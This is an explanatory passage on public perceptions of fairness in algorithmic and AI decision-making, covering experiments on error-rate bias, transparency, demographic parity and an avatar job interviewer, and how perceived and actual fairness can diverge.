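Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ran an experiment with 579 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The workers read that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who would qualify for better-paid work. Some saw a table in which the algorithm's error rates were nearly the same for every group, while others saw large gaps, such as 2.6 percent for men and 10.7 percent for women. Each worker was then told that the algorithm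 had passed or failed them, but the researchers had chosen the result at random.

The workers rated the algorithm's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. For people who had expected to pass, the researchers' estimates imply these averages:

| | Similar error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failed | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Failing lowered people's fairness rating of the algorithm by about one point, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.4. People who passed under the biased algorithm therefore rated it as fairer than people who failed under the unbiased one. Failing also lowered the rating among people who had expected to fail, so surprise doesn't explain the effect.

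Some workers read that the organisation published how the algorithm worked and how accurate it was, and others read that it published nothing. On average, this made no measurable difference to the ratings, but when the error rates were unequal, openness lowered the ratings by a further 0.3 to 0.4 points. Telling workers that staff would consider each decision case by case had no clear effect. Nobody received a reason for their own result, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an explanation they could use in an appeal.

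People's views also depend on the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people considered managers and algorithms equally fair at scheduling and assigning work, but thought managers were fairer at hiring and evaluating staff. They doubted that an algorithm had the intuition to judge a person.

People's idea of a fair result may also differ from the experts'. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which Srivastava, Heidari and Krause compared Americans' judgments of fairness with several mathematical definitions of it. Demographic parity, the simplest definition, matched those judgments best in both crime and skin cancer prediction.

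This preference for demographic parity could do harm in skin cancer screening. Suppose 40 of 1,000 people in one group have the disease and 10 of 1,000 in another, and a program flags 30 people in each. The program satisfies demographic parity, but it must miss at least ten cases in the first group and flag at least 20 healthy people in the second. Participants might have chosen differently if they had seen those consequences. The result also does not hold for every decision, since *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, found that people's preferences varied substantially with the setting and the task.

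Knowing more about computers seems to make people more favourable towards decisions made by algorithms. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, workers who knew less about computers rated the algorithm about 0.3 points lower. A Dutch survey by Araujo and colleagues, published in 2020, found that people who knew more about programming and algorithms considered automated decisions fairer, and that people who worried more about their privacy online considered them less fair.

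### An interviewer's face

How fair people think a decision is can depend on things unrelated to the decision. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) gave 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States a mock interview for a customer support job. The interviewer was a lifelike avatar that used a language model to talk with them for about three minutes. It looked like a Black or white man or woman, but its voice settings and four questions were the same in every version. Afterwards it rejected everyone with the same recorded message.

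Before the rejection, people trusted the avatar about equally whether or not it shared their race or sex. Afterwards, people whose avatar was of another race agreed more strongly that their ethnicity had affected how it treated them, averaging 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.82 for people whose avatar shared their race. Both averages are on the "disagree" side, so most people did not think the avatar was biased against them.

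People rated the result as less fair when the avatar shared only their race (an average of 2.62 out of 5) or only their sex (2.64) than when it shared both (2.92) or neither (2.90). Lau and colleagues suggest that people look harder at an interviewer who is like them in one way and unlike them in another. The evidence for this is thin, because the pattern was barely statistically significant and the researchers tested many other outcomes, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance. They also analysed the three countries together, so the study can't show whether Germans and Americans react differently.

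### When perceptions and fairness diverge

The avatar study shows how a bad procedure can seem fair. Lau and colleagues had decided to reject every applicant before the interviews began, yet one applicant called the decision "fair given my lack of experience". Many of the workers who passed Wang and colleagues' fake test were also satisfied with the process, although it chose who passed at random.

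People make this mistake because they see little of how a program works. An applicant sees her own result and perhaps a reason for it, but not what happened to everyone else. A real applicant who had sent one of the CVs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and heard nothing couldn't have known that it might have done better under another name. Patients whom the hospital program passed over for extra care probably didn't know that it had ranked them.

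People can just as easily mistake a fair decision for a biased one. The runner-up in a fair competition may sincerely think the judges were biased. Applicants who faced an avatar of another race were somewhat more suspicious, although the avatar's appearance did not affect the decision.

An organisation that judges its program by user ratings could improve the ratings without making the program any fairer. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, removing the bias would raise the average rating by about 0.4 points. Passing an extra 38 of every 100 people, whether or not they deserved to pass, would raise it by the same amount.

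Perceptions of fairness matter in their own right. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a study in which German students who considered an automated admissions procedure fair were less likely to want to leave a university that used it. Complaints and appeals can also reveal faults that a developer has missed.

People might still disagree about AI decisions even if they had perfect information. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if an AI tool had proved more accurate. Some may not believe the proof. Others may want a person who can answer their questions and take responsibility for a mistake, which a more accurate tool would not give them.
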